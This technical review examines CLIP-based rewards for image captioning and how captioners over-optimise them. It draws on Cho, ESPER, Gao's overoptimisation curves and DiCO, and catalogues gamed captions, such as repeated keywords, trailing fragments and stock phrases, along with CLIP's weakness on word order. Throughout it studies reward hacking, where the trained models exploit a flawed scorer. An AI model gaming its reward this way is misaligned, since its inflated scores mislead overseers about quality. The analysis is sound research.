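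| CIDEr reward | 12.8 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIPScore reward | 13.9 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 13.0 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIPScore + grammar | 19.3 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

The CLIPScore reward's largest gain over the CIDEr reward is on backgrounds, where it scores 20.8 against 13.1. With the grammar score added, the lead over CIDEr is smallest for objects. Cho and colleagues infer that COCO's reference captions cover objects more than backgrounds or relations.

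Word recall has a serious flaw as a test of these captions because it does not penalise extra words. A caption can repeat itself or trail off into "motion stance" without lowering its score. The captioner trained on CLIPScore alone has the highest object recall, ahead of the version that writes readable sentences. The published code makes the problem slightly worse because it also matches words inside other words, so "in" counts as present if the caption contains "building". This favours longer captions.

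The first column is more informative, because captions lose CIDEr points for words that the annotators did not use. There the CLIPScore reward is hardly better than teacher forcing, and the version with the grammar head, which writes specific and readable captions, is clearly ahead of everything else. Its lead when the references are detailed supports the argument that COCO's short references were unfair to it.

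### What people preferred

In the human study, Cho and colleagues compared captions from the CLIPScore-plus-grammar reward with captions from teacher forcing and from the CIDEr reward, using 50 images from Conceptual Captions. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw two captions at a time and chose the one that described the image better, or called it a tie. For each of five criteria, ten workers judged all 50 pairs, giving 500 judgements per comparison. The table shows the percentage of judgements for and against the CLIPScore-plus-grammar captions, and the rest are ties.

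| Criterion | Against teacher forcing | Against CIDEr reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.0 to 41.8 | 51.0 to 30.8 |
| Background | 52.8 to 35.0 | 53.9 to 25.4 |
| Objects | 52.0 to 36.6 | 55.2 to 32.8 |
| Attributes | 57.2 to 36.8 | 55.8 to 37.2 |
| Relations | 44.6 to 44.2 | 49.2 to 39.6 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that annotators "strongly prefer" the new captions on all criteria. This fairly describes the comparison with CIDEr, at least for the overall verdict and the background. It overstates the comparison with teacher forcing, where judgements on relations split almost evenly, 223 to 221.

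Overall, workers preferred the CLIP-rewarded captions to the teacher-forced ones by 245 judgements to 209. If every worker had flipped a coin, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. The real uncertainty is greater, because ten people judging the same pair tend to agree, and there were only 50 pairs. The gap over the CIDEr-rewarded captions, 255 to 154, is much harder to attribute to chance.

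The results also suggest that people liked the CIDEr-trained captions less than those from teacher forcing alone, though nobody compared the two directly. If so, much of the preference for CLIP-trained captions over CIDEr-trained ones may reflect CIDEr's faults rather than CLIP's merits. The study left out human captions and the broken captions produced by training on CLIPScore alone. It supports only the narrower claim that, with a grammar score added to the CLIP reward, people found the captions better than CIDEr-trained ones and at least about as good as those from teacher forcing alone.

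### ESPER: a CLIP reward without paired captions

Cho and colleagues started with a captioner that could already describe images. Yu, Chung and colleagues published *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* in the same month, May 2022. They used CLIP's score to teach GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, about images from scratch. They trained their system, ESPER, without pairing any image with a human caption of it. In 2023, they published a revised version of the paper as *Fusing Pre-trained Language Models with Multimodal Prompts through Reinforcement Learning*.

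GPT-2 stays frozen throughout. CLIP turns the image into a vector, and a small network with two layers turns that vector into ten more, which go into GPT-2 where the vectors of the first ten words would normally go. Only this small network learns, and it has about 8 million weights. GPT-2 then continues the "text" by sampling, and CLIP scores the result. The reward is

$$r = 50\cdot\cos(c,v) - 10$$

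so a cosine of 0.20 earns nothing and every further 0.02 earns one point. The constants keep the average reward near zero.

ESPER uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead of self-critical training. PPO limits how much a single update can change the probability of a sampled text. ESPER's baseline comes from a second network that learns to predict the reward, whereas Cho and colleagues used the greedy caption's score as the baseline.

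Yu and colleagues expected trouble from incoherent texts with high rewards, and named it as reward hacking. Besides freezing GPT-2, they added three terms to the reward:

- A KL penalty, which is a cost for moving the word probabilities away from those of the original model. For each token, the cost is the difference between its log-probability with the image and its log-probability under plain GPT-2. If the image raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the difference is 2.3.
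- A penalty for improbable text. A text-only model computes the negative log-probability of each token, and the penalty applies if this exceeds 70 divided by the length of the text. In a text of 10 tokens, the limit corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100. In a text of 20 tokens it is about 1 in 33, so long texts have to be more predictable.
- A repetition penalty, which counts repeated sequences of one, two and three tokens.

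The second term seems well suited to the failure Cho and colleagues ran into. A text-only model would presumably give "stance ear stance" a very low probability after a sentence about elephants, however much the phrase raised CLIP's score. The third term addresses "macaroni and macaroni" directly.

ESPER's results on COCO depend heavily on style. With ordinary GPT-2, it reached a CIDEr of 29.1. First fine-tuning GPT-2 on several collections of text, including COCO's captions without their images, raised CIDEr to 78.2. The best earlier method without paired captions scored 63.6. ZeroCap, which uses CLIP to steer GPT-2 word by word as it generates a caption, scored 14.6 and took 65 seconds per image, a hundred times as long as ESPER.

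This is far above the 11.2 that Cho and colleagues got from CLIPScore alone, although their captioner started at 110.3 and ESPER started with no knowledge of which caption belongs to which image. Human raters also scored ESPER's captions fairly well. On a scale of 1 to 5, the captions got 4.12 for fluency and 3.67 for relevance to the image, compared with 4.34 and 4.47 for human captions.

The small network also learned more about images than how to raise CLIP's score. When Yu and colleagues then trained it on paired captions, with GPT-2 still frozen, it reached a CIDEr of 103.1, compared with 94.4 for the same network starting from random weights.

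It's harder to say which safeguard was responsible. The two systems differ in almost everything, from the language model to the training algorithm, and Yu and colleagues report no run with one of the safeguards removed. Their stopping rule offered little protection, because it ended training only when CLIP's cosine on the validation images stopped rising or after 50 passes through the data. If the captions had got worse while the cosine kept rising, training would have continued up to that limit.

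Some captions were still repetitive. In a version of ESPER for sound, with a CLIP-like audio model as the scorer, one caption reads "A toilet is flushed and flushed again". Captions for video frames also tended to repeat themselves. The researchers attributed this to a reward without strong enough regularisation, since repeating words that already fit the image is an easy way to raise CLIP's score. The repetition penalty may have been too weak. Its scaling factor is 0.025, so if the reward terms were simply added and a repeated word counted as one, repeating a word would increase the total reward whenever it raised the cosine by more than 0.0005.

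## How does over-optimisation show in the captions and the numbers?

Cho and colleagues reported scores only for finished captioners, so readers cannot tell when the captions began to deteriorate. To find out, researchers have to track both the reward and a quality measure that is not part of it throughout training. Typically, the reward keeps rising, while the other measure rises at first and then falls.

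### The curve in language models

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to this pattern in text-only language models. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to mark the better text in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

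They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model as it is, draws $n$ texts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm ESPER uses. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model by the KL divergence, which is the log-probability difference in ESPER's KL penalty, summed over a text and averaged over texts from the optimised model. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 5.9 for the best of 1,000 texts. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and the gold score set to zero for the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

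$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper rise, and a larger $\beta$ an earlier fall. For best-of-n the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training.

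Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n$ = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the data to $n$ = 60,000. They also interpret the formula's two constants. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as the texts move away from those the proxy learned from, and they attribute $\beta$ mostly to these errors. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It had the same kind of effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

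Several later papers have tested the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preferences between texts without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' second formula fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the resulting texts, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. Their highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The square root of the logarithm rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range, so more data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

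Retraining the proxy on fresh texts as the language model changes can also delay the fall. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

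All these tests used a model as the judge. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They shifted weight towards the texts with high proxy scores and predicted the gain in human ratings as $A\sqrt{\text{KL}} + B\,\text{KL}$, which is the best-of-n formula with $B = -\beta$. The formula predicted ratings of new texts better than a version without the second term. But they checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two texts, so the human ratings support the early part of the curve but don't test the fall. Choi and colleagues say that a negative $B$ indicates that the gain is levelling off, not that it will collapse.

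Not every proxy produces a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three other possible patterns: steady improvement, decline from the start, and decline followed by recovery. A proxy that overrates every text by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising it does no harm.

### CLIPScore rewards with three image encoders

The clearest captioning example comes from Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*. Their method, DiCO, keeps the captioner close to its starting point. For comparison, they also ran ordinary self-critical training with CLIPScore as the only reward. The captioner was a small transformer, and they tried three CLIP image encoders for its visual input: RN50, a convolutional network, and the transformers ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

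The table shows scores on COCO's test images before and after this training. The "before" scores are for the captioner trained with teacher forcing alone. Most come from Moratelli and colleagues' paper, which uses the same captioner to study a self-trained reward model. PAC-Score works like CLIPScore but uses a CLIP model further trained on cleaner captions.

| Image encoder | CLIPScore | PAC-Score | R@1 | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption | Classified as grammatical (after) |
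|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 0.743 → 0.804 | 0.817 → 0.837 | 21.2 → 36.9 | 109.8 → 3.1 | 1.5 → 11.8 | 24.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.755 → 0.851 | 0.830 → 0.846 | 24.8 → 43.4 | 112.4 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 11.2 | 3.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.758 → 0.865 | 0.831 → 0.834 | 27.7 → 43.3 | 126.6 → 1.1 | 1.4 → 8.8 | 2.6% |

The captioner with the largest gain in CLIPScore has the fewest grammatical captions and the smallest gain in PAC-Score. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, but over-optimisation would produce this order. Even this captioner's PAC-Score rose, however. The CLIP model in PAC-Score is derived from the one in the reward and probably shares many of its errors, so a steady PAC-Score is no evidence that the captions are still good.

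CIDEr can mislead in the other direction, falling a long way when captions only become more specific, as in Honda and colleagues' experiment. A fall to 1.1 is far too large for greater specificity to explain, but the exact value still means little. The RN50 captioner here has a lower CIDEr than Cho and colleagues' captioner trained on CLIPScore alone (3.1 against 11.2) but a higher BLEU-4 (14.3 against 6.2), so the two metrics give opposite rankings of how close the captions are to the references. This is probably because these captions are long and CIDEr-D penalises length.

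The grammar percentages also need some caution because they come from a learned text classifier. Moratelli and colleagues give no percentage for human captions or for the captioners before this training, so it is unclear how close to 100% a good captioner would get. The classifier also seems lenient, since it passed more than 70% of the captions from runs with PAC-Score as the reward, although most of the printed examples from those runs repeat themselves. The counts of repeated words are simpler and harder to dispute. An ordinary caption repeats a word or two, often "a", while captions from these runs repeat about ten.

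Human judgements show over-optimisation in at least one captioner. Moratelli and colleagues showed people captions from Cho and colleagues' captioners next to DiCO's, for images from COCO's test set. They asked which caption would be more helpful to someone who could not see the image, and which was more correct. Captions trained on CLIPScore alone won 11.2% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 17.9% for correctness, with ties counted as half. Captions trained with the added grammar score won 41.3% and 36.7%. R@1 ranks these two captioners in the opposite order, so it rose even as people liked the captions less.

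### How soon the fall begins

Moratelli and colleagues also plotted the scores during training. With self-critical training, the reward rose sharply and immediately, while CIDEr and the reference-based versions of CLIPScore and PAC-Score fell. In their paper on the self-trained reward model, they write that this took only a few steps.

The captioners got worse than the table shows, because for every run the researchers kept the version with the highest reference-based score on the validation images. That score is RefCLIPScore when CLIPScore is the reward. When PAC-Score was the reward, the version with the highest equivalent score came from the first epoch, or first pass through the training data, which is about 7,000 updates at their batch size of 16 if each image comes up once.

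Even the version that the rule selected had a lower RefCLIPScore than the starting point, 0.793 compared with 0.811, when CLIPScore was the reward and ViT-L/14 the encoder. RefCLIPScore combines CLIPScore, which rose by 0.107, with the caption's similarity to the closest reference caption. Solving the formula for that similarity, using average scores in place of individual ones, gives a fall from about 0.87 to about 0.73. By CLIP's measure, the captions had moved a long way from human captions, but the reward did not include this similarity.

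This looks more like a decline from the start than the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. R@1 improved, so the captions probably gained some real detail, and a brief improvement during the first epoch could have gone unnoticed. But early stopping can't help much if the best time to stop is before the first checkpoint.

### Four kinds of gamed caption

The failures fall into a few kinds. The examples here come from Moratelli and colleagues' runs with PAC-Score as the reward, where the failures were similar but less severe.

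- *Repeated keywords.* A caption for a pair of old scissors in a garden contains "rusty rusty rusty" and then several more repetitions of the word.
- *Trailing fragments.* A caption about people playing frisbee starts normally and ends in "surface outside surface poles leg". Other captions stop in the middle of a phrase. Moratelli and colleagues give "a man playing with a cat in" as a typical case.
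- *Lists of background objects.* A caption for a pizza on a picnic table goes on "with serving dish with other foods on grass outside clear surface". Some of these things may well be in the picture, but no reader would want them listed like this.
- *Stock phrases.* The same wording turns up for image after image, whether or not it tells the reader anything.

A reader can spot the first three kinds in a single caption, but has to compare several captions to notice stock phrases. Moratelli and colleagues print captions for the same five photographs (a wet street, a football match, a frisbee game, a motorcycle and a pizza) after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 updates. After 10,000 updates, four of the five captions end with "in background". After 50,000, all five contain "surface", which none of the earlier captions did, and after 100,000, four contain "surface poles".

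The phrase "in background" fits nearly every photograph, so adding it to captions undoes part of what the CLIP reward was meant to achieve. The captions still have specific words near the beginning, but as a set they become more alike. Chaffin and colleagues observed the same thing with Cho and colleagues' reward. In their experiments, captions from models trained with that reward overlapped with one another more than captions from teacher-forced models did. CLIP gives high scores to phrases like "in the background" and "in the foreground", and these phrases pass a grammar check because they are grammatical.

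### Collapse through negative rewards

Gamed captions spread because they score above the baseline, so training makes them more likely. Chaffin and colleagues describe how training can also produce broken captions by penalising well-formed ones. Suppose the captioner produces "a group of boats sitting in the water". This caption isn't specific, so it scores below the baseline, and the resulting negative reward makes it less likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so other captions become more likely, but the reward doesn't specify which ones. Chaffin and colleagues therefore say that a negative reward, unlike a positive one, pushes the captioner away "in an unknown direction".

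The arithmetic for a single word shows how this works. If the captioner picked word $w$ and the caption's advantage over the baseline is $A$, a training step changes the raw score $z_v$ of each word $v$ in the vocabulary in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\, A \log p(w) = \begin{cases} A\,(1-p(w)) & \text{if } v = w\\ -A\,p(v) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If "sitting" had a probability of 0.60, "floating" had 0.30, and thousands of other words shared the remaining 0.10, an advantage of −0.05 would lower the score of "sitting" by 0.020, raise that of "floating" by 0.015, and raise the scores of all the others by 0.005 in total. CLIP has scored none of these alternatives for this image. One such step does little harm, since the most likely alternative gains the most and is usually a sensible word. But beam search returns some of the captioner's most probable captions. If these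 keep earning less reward than the baseline, training keeps moving probability from fluent sentences to captions that CLIP has not scored, and the captioner may lose its ability to write grammatically.

Chaffin and colleagues offer this as an explanation but did not test it separately. The two routes should affect the reward differently, however. If a captioner is exploiting the reward, the reward rises as the captions get worse, as in the three CLIPScore runs above. If it is only losing its grammar, there is no reason to expect the reward to rise. Moratelli and colleagues report one run of the second kind, with CLIPScore as the reward, ViT-L/14 as the encoder and PPO in place of self-critical training. CIDEr fell from 126.6 to 2.3, but CLIPScore also fell, from 0.758 to 0.732, and R@1 fell from 27.7 to 19.5. Since the reward fell, this was not over-optimisation. The collapse fits Chaffin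 and colleagues' explanation, though poorly chosen training settings could also have caused it.

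## Why does CLIP give high scores to bad captions?

CLIPScore became popular because its scores matched human judgements better than those of older metrics, so CLIP's high scores for gamed captions are puzzling at first.

### How well CLIPScore agrees with people

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore and other metrics with human judgements from several datasets. In Flickr8K-Expert, experts gave captions about 17,000 grades, from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). They measured each metric's agreement with these grades using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends on how often the metric and the raters put two captions in the same order. Multiplied by 100, it was 51.2 for CLIPScore, 43.9 for CIDEr and 44.9 for SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references.

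CLIPScore can also detect a single wrong noun. The FOIL dataset pairs COCO reference captions with copies that have one noun changed, for example from "motorcycle" to "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of 32,000 pairs. CIDEr did so in 82.5% of pairs with one other reference caption for comparison, and in 90.6% with four.

CLIPScore is much less accurate when both captions are correct. In Pascal-50S, 48 people judged each pair of captions, and the metric has to pick the one that most of them preferred. CLIPScore was right for 99.3% of the pairs in which one human caption was wrong for the image, but for only 56.5% of the pairs with two correct human captions. On pairs with two correct human captions, CIDEr got 65.1%, and always picking the longer caption would get 51.7%. The comparison favours CIDEr somewhat, because the judges saw a reference caption instead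 of the image. For two machine captions of the same image, the case closest to training, CLIPScore got 70.4% and CIDEr 64.8%.

CLIPScore is very good at detecting whether a caption matches an image, but much less good at ranking captions that do. Self-critical training relies on this ranking, since the sampled and greedy captions usually describe the same things.

These tests also contain only ordinary captions. The Flickr8K-Expert grades date from 2013 and FOIL from 2017, years before CLIP existed, so nobody could have written the captions to score well with it. A metric can do well on such captions and still fail on those that a captioner produces after being trained to maximise that metric.

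### Selection favours errors

Suppose a caption's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, which would make this a very good metric.

If we draw 1,000 captions and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average, because the largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages 3.24 and the score's standard deviation is √2. Quality and error contribute equally to the score on average, so the selected caption's expected quality is half of that, about 2.3. The score therefore overstates its quality by about 2.3 on average, although the average error over all captions is zero. Selection still helps, because a random caption has an expected quality of 0. This is the harmless kind of error that Gao and colleagues described.

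The outcome is worse if the metric makes very large errors on a few captions. Suppose it also overrates one caption in 1,000 by 10 points, for reasons unrelated to the caption's quality. This barely affects the correlation, which falls from 0.71 to 0.69, and a test on a few thousand ordinary captions would hardly detect it. But a draw of 1,000 captions has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated caption, which then nearly always gets the highest score. The expected quality of the top-scoring caption falls from 2.3 to about 1.0.

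If the errors have heavier tails, the gain can vanish. For example, if they follow a Cauchy distribution, the largest of 1,000 is typically several hundred. This is far larger than any difference in quality, so the winner is on average hardly better than a random caption. CLIP's errors cannot be that extreme, because a cosine is at most 1, but they can still be large compared with the small differences between competing captions.

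Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to keeping the best of 1,000 captions, but on a larger scale. While Cho and colleagues trained their captioner, CLIP scored about 2.8 million beam-search captions. The captioner uses the same weights for every image, so a phrase that gets an undeserved reward for one image also becomes more likely for others.

### What CLIP's training leaves out

The example treats errors as random, but CLIP's errors follow from how it was trained. In theory, the best similarity for CLIP's matching task is

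$$\frac{v\cdot c}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{image})}{p(\text{text})} + \text{a constant}$$

where the numerator is the probability that the text accompanies this image, and the denominator is how common the text is overall. Bad grammar makes a text rarer in both places. Suppose that "a dog catching a frisbee" has a probability of one in a million overall and one in a thousand for a certain photograph. If a scrambled version is 10,000 times rarer in both cases, the ratio is still 1,000 and the score is the same. Even a version of CLIP that solved its training task perfectly would have no reason to mark the scrambled caption down, provided that people scramble captions equally often for all images.

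An experiment without CLIP in the captioner supports this explanation. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, steered an ordinary captioner towards texts for which this ratio is high. They changed only the way it picks words, so that it favours captions with a high value of

$$p(\text{text})\left(\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{image})}{p(\text{text})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

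With γ = 1, this is ordinary greedy decoding. With γ = 2, CLIPScore rose from 0.775 to 0.808 and R@1 from 26.5 to 44.6, while CIDEr fell from 126.1 to 78.6. With γ = 3, the captions became clearly less grammatical and began to repeat words. CLIP provided none of the training signal here, so its errors can't have made the captions worse. Some loss of grammar seems to come with any score that measures only how strongly a text identifies its image.

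A perfect CLIP would distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", because the word order changes which picture fits. But training rarely requires this distinction, because almost no texts in the same batch use the same words in a different order. Recognising the horse and the grass is usually enough to find the match. The same is probably true of counts and spatial relations.

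Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, measured how much retrieval depends on word order. With intact COCO captions, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the test images. With the words of every caption shuffled, it did so for 34.1%. In caption-to-image retrieval, R@1 fell from 30.1% to 20.5%. CLIP therefore kept about two thirds of its retrieval performance without the original word order. They conclude that a model can do well at contrastive training while treating a text as a bag of words, so the training does little to make it learn more.

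As *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) explains, CLIP was also trained on text that reads very differently from captions, namely alt-texts, the descriptions attached to images on web pages. This difference was the reason for developing PAC-Score.

### Tests of word order and relations

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a benchmark called ARO, with more than 50,000 test cases. In its word-order test, CLIP scores a COCO image against its caption and four rearranged versions, one of which swaps the nouns and adjectives. The original got the highest score 46% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. So CLIP's scores somewhat favour normal word order, but more than half the time a rearranged version scored higher.

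Two other tests use grammatical sentences. In the first, CLIP chose between pairs such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". It was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did about equally well in the second test, which swapped the two things in a relation. For "to the left of" and "to the right of", which account for most of the relation cases, it was right 49% of the time.

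Winoground is smaller and harder. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had four experts write 400 pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order and find a photograph for each caption. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". There are three scores:

- The text score counts an example as correct if each image gets the right caption.
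- The image score counts it if each caption gets the right image.
- The group score requires both.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

The text score matters most for a reward because self-critical training compares two captions of the same image. CLIP's text score is only slightly better than chance.

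CLIP's group score is well below chance, which seems odd for a model that merely lacks information. The usual cause is that one caption scores higher with both images, so the example always counts as wrong, whereas guessing would sometimes get it right. This is a problem when CLIP is used as a reward, because a captioner can learn wording that scores well with any image, such as the stock phrases in gamed captions.

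Some failures on Winoground have causes other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. But people got 85.5% of the examples right, so these difficulties can explain only a small part of the gap between models and people.

### Tests of CLIPScore itself

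Winoground and ARO test CLIP as a general model of images and text. Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested CLIPScore as a metric for captions. They took questions about images that a model had answered wrongly, such as what colour someone's trousers are, and turned the wrong answer and the right one into two otherwise similar sentences. The wrong answers are plausible mistakes, often a colour or object that appears somewhere in the picture.

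CLIPScore failed to give the correct sentence the higher score in 46.3% of 38,383 such pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. People failed in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000, and some of those failures were probably due to faulty sentences or to "wrong" answers that were right.

This is consistent with the 87.2% on FOIL because FOIL's errors are easier to detect. A swapped noun usually names an object that isn't in the picture, which CLIP detects well. It is much worse at detecting a wrong colour, number or place when the objects are right. In another experiment, CLIPScore ranked a sentence below its negated version 41.4% of the time.

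Grammar also has little effect on the score. Shuffling a correct sentence did not lower its CLIPScore in 34.3% of 214,354 cases. PAC-Score did worse on this test, even though its CLIP model had extra training. UMIC, which uses a model trained to tell reference captions from altered ones, failed in only 9.2% of cases. This suggests that the insensitivity comes from how a scorer is trained and can be avoided. However, UMIC was no better than the others at finding plausible mistakes.

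The most useful experiment for understanding gamed captions compares how good grammar and naming more objects affect CLIPScore. For 19,412 COCO images, Ahmadi and Agrawal wrote simple sentences naming one, two or three objects in the image, such as "There is a person and a sports ball", and then shuffled the words. The table shows the average CLIPScores, which have been rescaled and are comparable only within this experiment.

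| Objects named | Normal word order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.449 | 0.445 |
| Two | 0.512 | 0.499 |
| Three | 0.561 | 0.540 |

It is reasonable for a sentence that names more of the picture to score higher, but going from two objects to three raises the score by 0.049, while shuffling the words of a three-object sentence lowers it by only 0.021. A captioner that sacrifices grammar to fit in one more object therefore scores higher, and the lists of background objects in gamed captions look very much like the result. In a separate test, naming a large object also scored higher than naming a small one from the same image, even when the sentence about the large object was shuffled.

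CLIP can even score nonsense above a correct sentence if the nonsense names an object in the image. For one photograph of a giraffe, the correct sentence "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405, while "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736. The average gap was much smaller. Over 23,841 images and questions, absurd sentences with an object from the image averaged 0.526, correct sentences 0.501, and plausible wrong answers 0.474.

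### Newer models of the same type

Most captioning experiments use the original CLIP from 2021, but much better models of this type now exist. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (Gomes, Zerva and Martins, 2025) computed CLIPScore with 19 of them. On Flickr8K-Expert, the correlation with human grades rose from 51.5 with the original ViT-B/32 to 56.6 with Apple's DFN, which is about nine times as large and was trained on 5 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million.

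The improvement on word order and relations has been smaller. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, tested 22 encoder models on several existing benchmarks and a new one. SugarCrepe most resembles the task of a captioning reward, because the model compares a correct caption and a fluent wrong one for the same image. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption with different wording, and both correct captions must score higher than the wrong one. Winoground and CompoSET use the group score.

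| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Winoground | CompoSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| NegCLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.4 | 67.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| MetaCLIP-2 H/14 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| DFN H/14 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M/14 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 15.2 | 13.9 |

Guessing would score 50% on SugarCrepe and 16.7% on Winoground and CompoSET. On SugarCrepe, the best model in the table still gives the wrong caption a higher score about one time in six. Even this result may overstate the model's ability, because *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes SugarCrepe as hackable and SugarCrepe++ as more trustworthy.

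To make CLIP more sensitive to word order, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it further on COCO, with rearranged captions as extra wrong answers and similar images in each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, picked the correctly ordered caption in ARO 86% of the time, up from 46%, so word order is learnable. But its accuracy stayed at 50% for left and right, and fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". NegCLIP may have learned which sentences sound normal more than which ones fit the picture. If so, using it as a reward would help to reject broken captions, but not false ones. Other versions of this training have also done little for spatial relations. On What's Up, a test of prepositions, *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) reports 41.0% for CLIP and between 39.8% and 43.9% for versions trained to understand relations better.

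CompoSET has 1,776 pairs of generated images that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin, with captions that differ in the same detail. All 22 models scored below chance. When one object changed colour, their group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When two objects swapped colours, so that both captions contained the same words, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less. These results seem more likely to come from a fixed preference for one of the captions or images than from a systematic preference for the wrong assignment of colours, which is what Delisle and Perona conclude. They found a fixed preference in What's Up, where CLIP was right in 92.2% of cases where "on" was correct and 22.3% of cases where "under" was.

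A low score on CompoSET doesn't by itself make a model a bad reward, because the group score also requires the model to tell two nearly identical images apart, while a captioning reward only has to compare captions. The more important problem for rewards is that these models get worse as captions get longer. The best model's group score fell from 14.6% with short captions to 12.4% with long ones that differed in the same phrase. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay et al., 2026) similarly found that SigLIP 2 and several other models get worse at noticing a wrong attribute as a caption contains more attributes, and that the same is true of objects and relations. Training for specific captions adds such details, so it probably makes false ones harder for the reward to detect.

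Models that process the image and text together can do better. On 200 CompoSET examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a group score of 42.5% when asked to choose between two options, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12% and 13%.

### Searching for high-scoring text directly

All these tests use sentences that people or programs wrote in advance. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) instead searches for text with a high CLIP score. The goal was to find prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture, and the method uses no captioner and no model of English.

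The search starts with eight random tokens, each represented by a vector. At every step, the program finds the real token nearest to each vector and computes how small changes to those tokens' vectors would affect the cosine with the image. It then adjusts the original vectors, which need not correspond to any token, in the direction that should raise the cosine. Small changes can add up over many steps until a different token becomes the nearest. After 3,000 steps, the program returns the nearest real tokens.

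Wen and colleagues' search produces texts that mix relevant words with gibberish. The text for a picture of a campfire under the night sky contained "milkyway" and "campfire", and other texts included emojis. Kornblith and colleagues describe the texts as ungrammatical. They are direct evidence that text no person would write as a caption can raise CLIP's similarity, and that nothing in the score keeps the search close to ordinary English. Wen and colleagues' main results compare generated images with the originals, so they don't show how much higher such strings would score than a good human caption.

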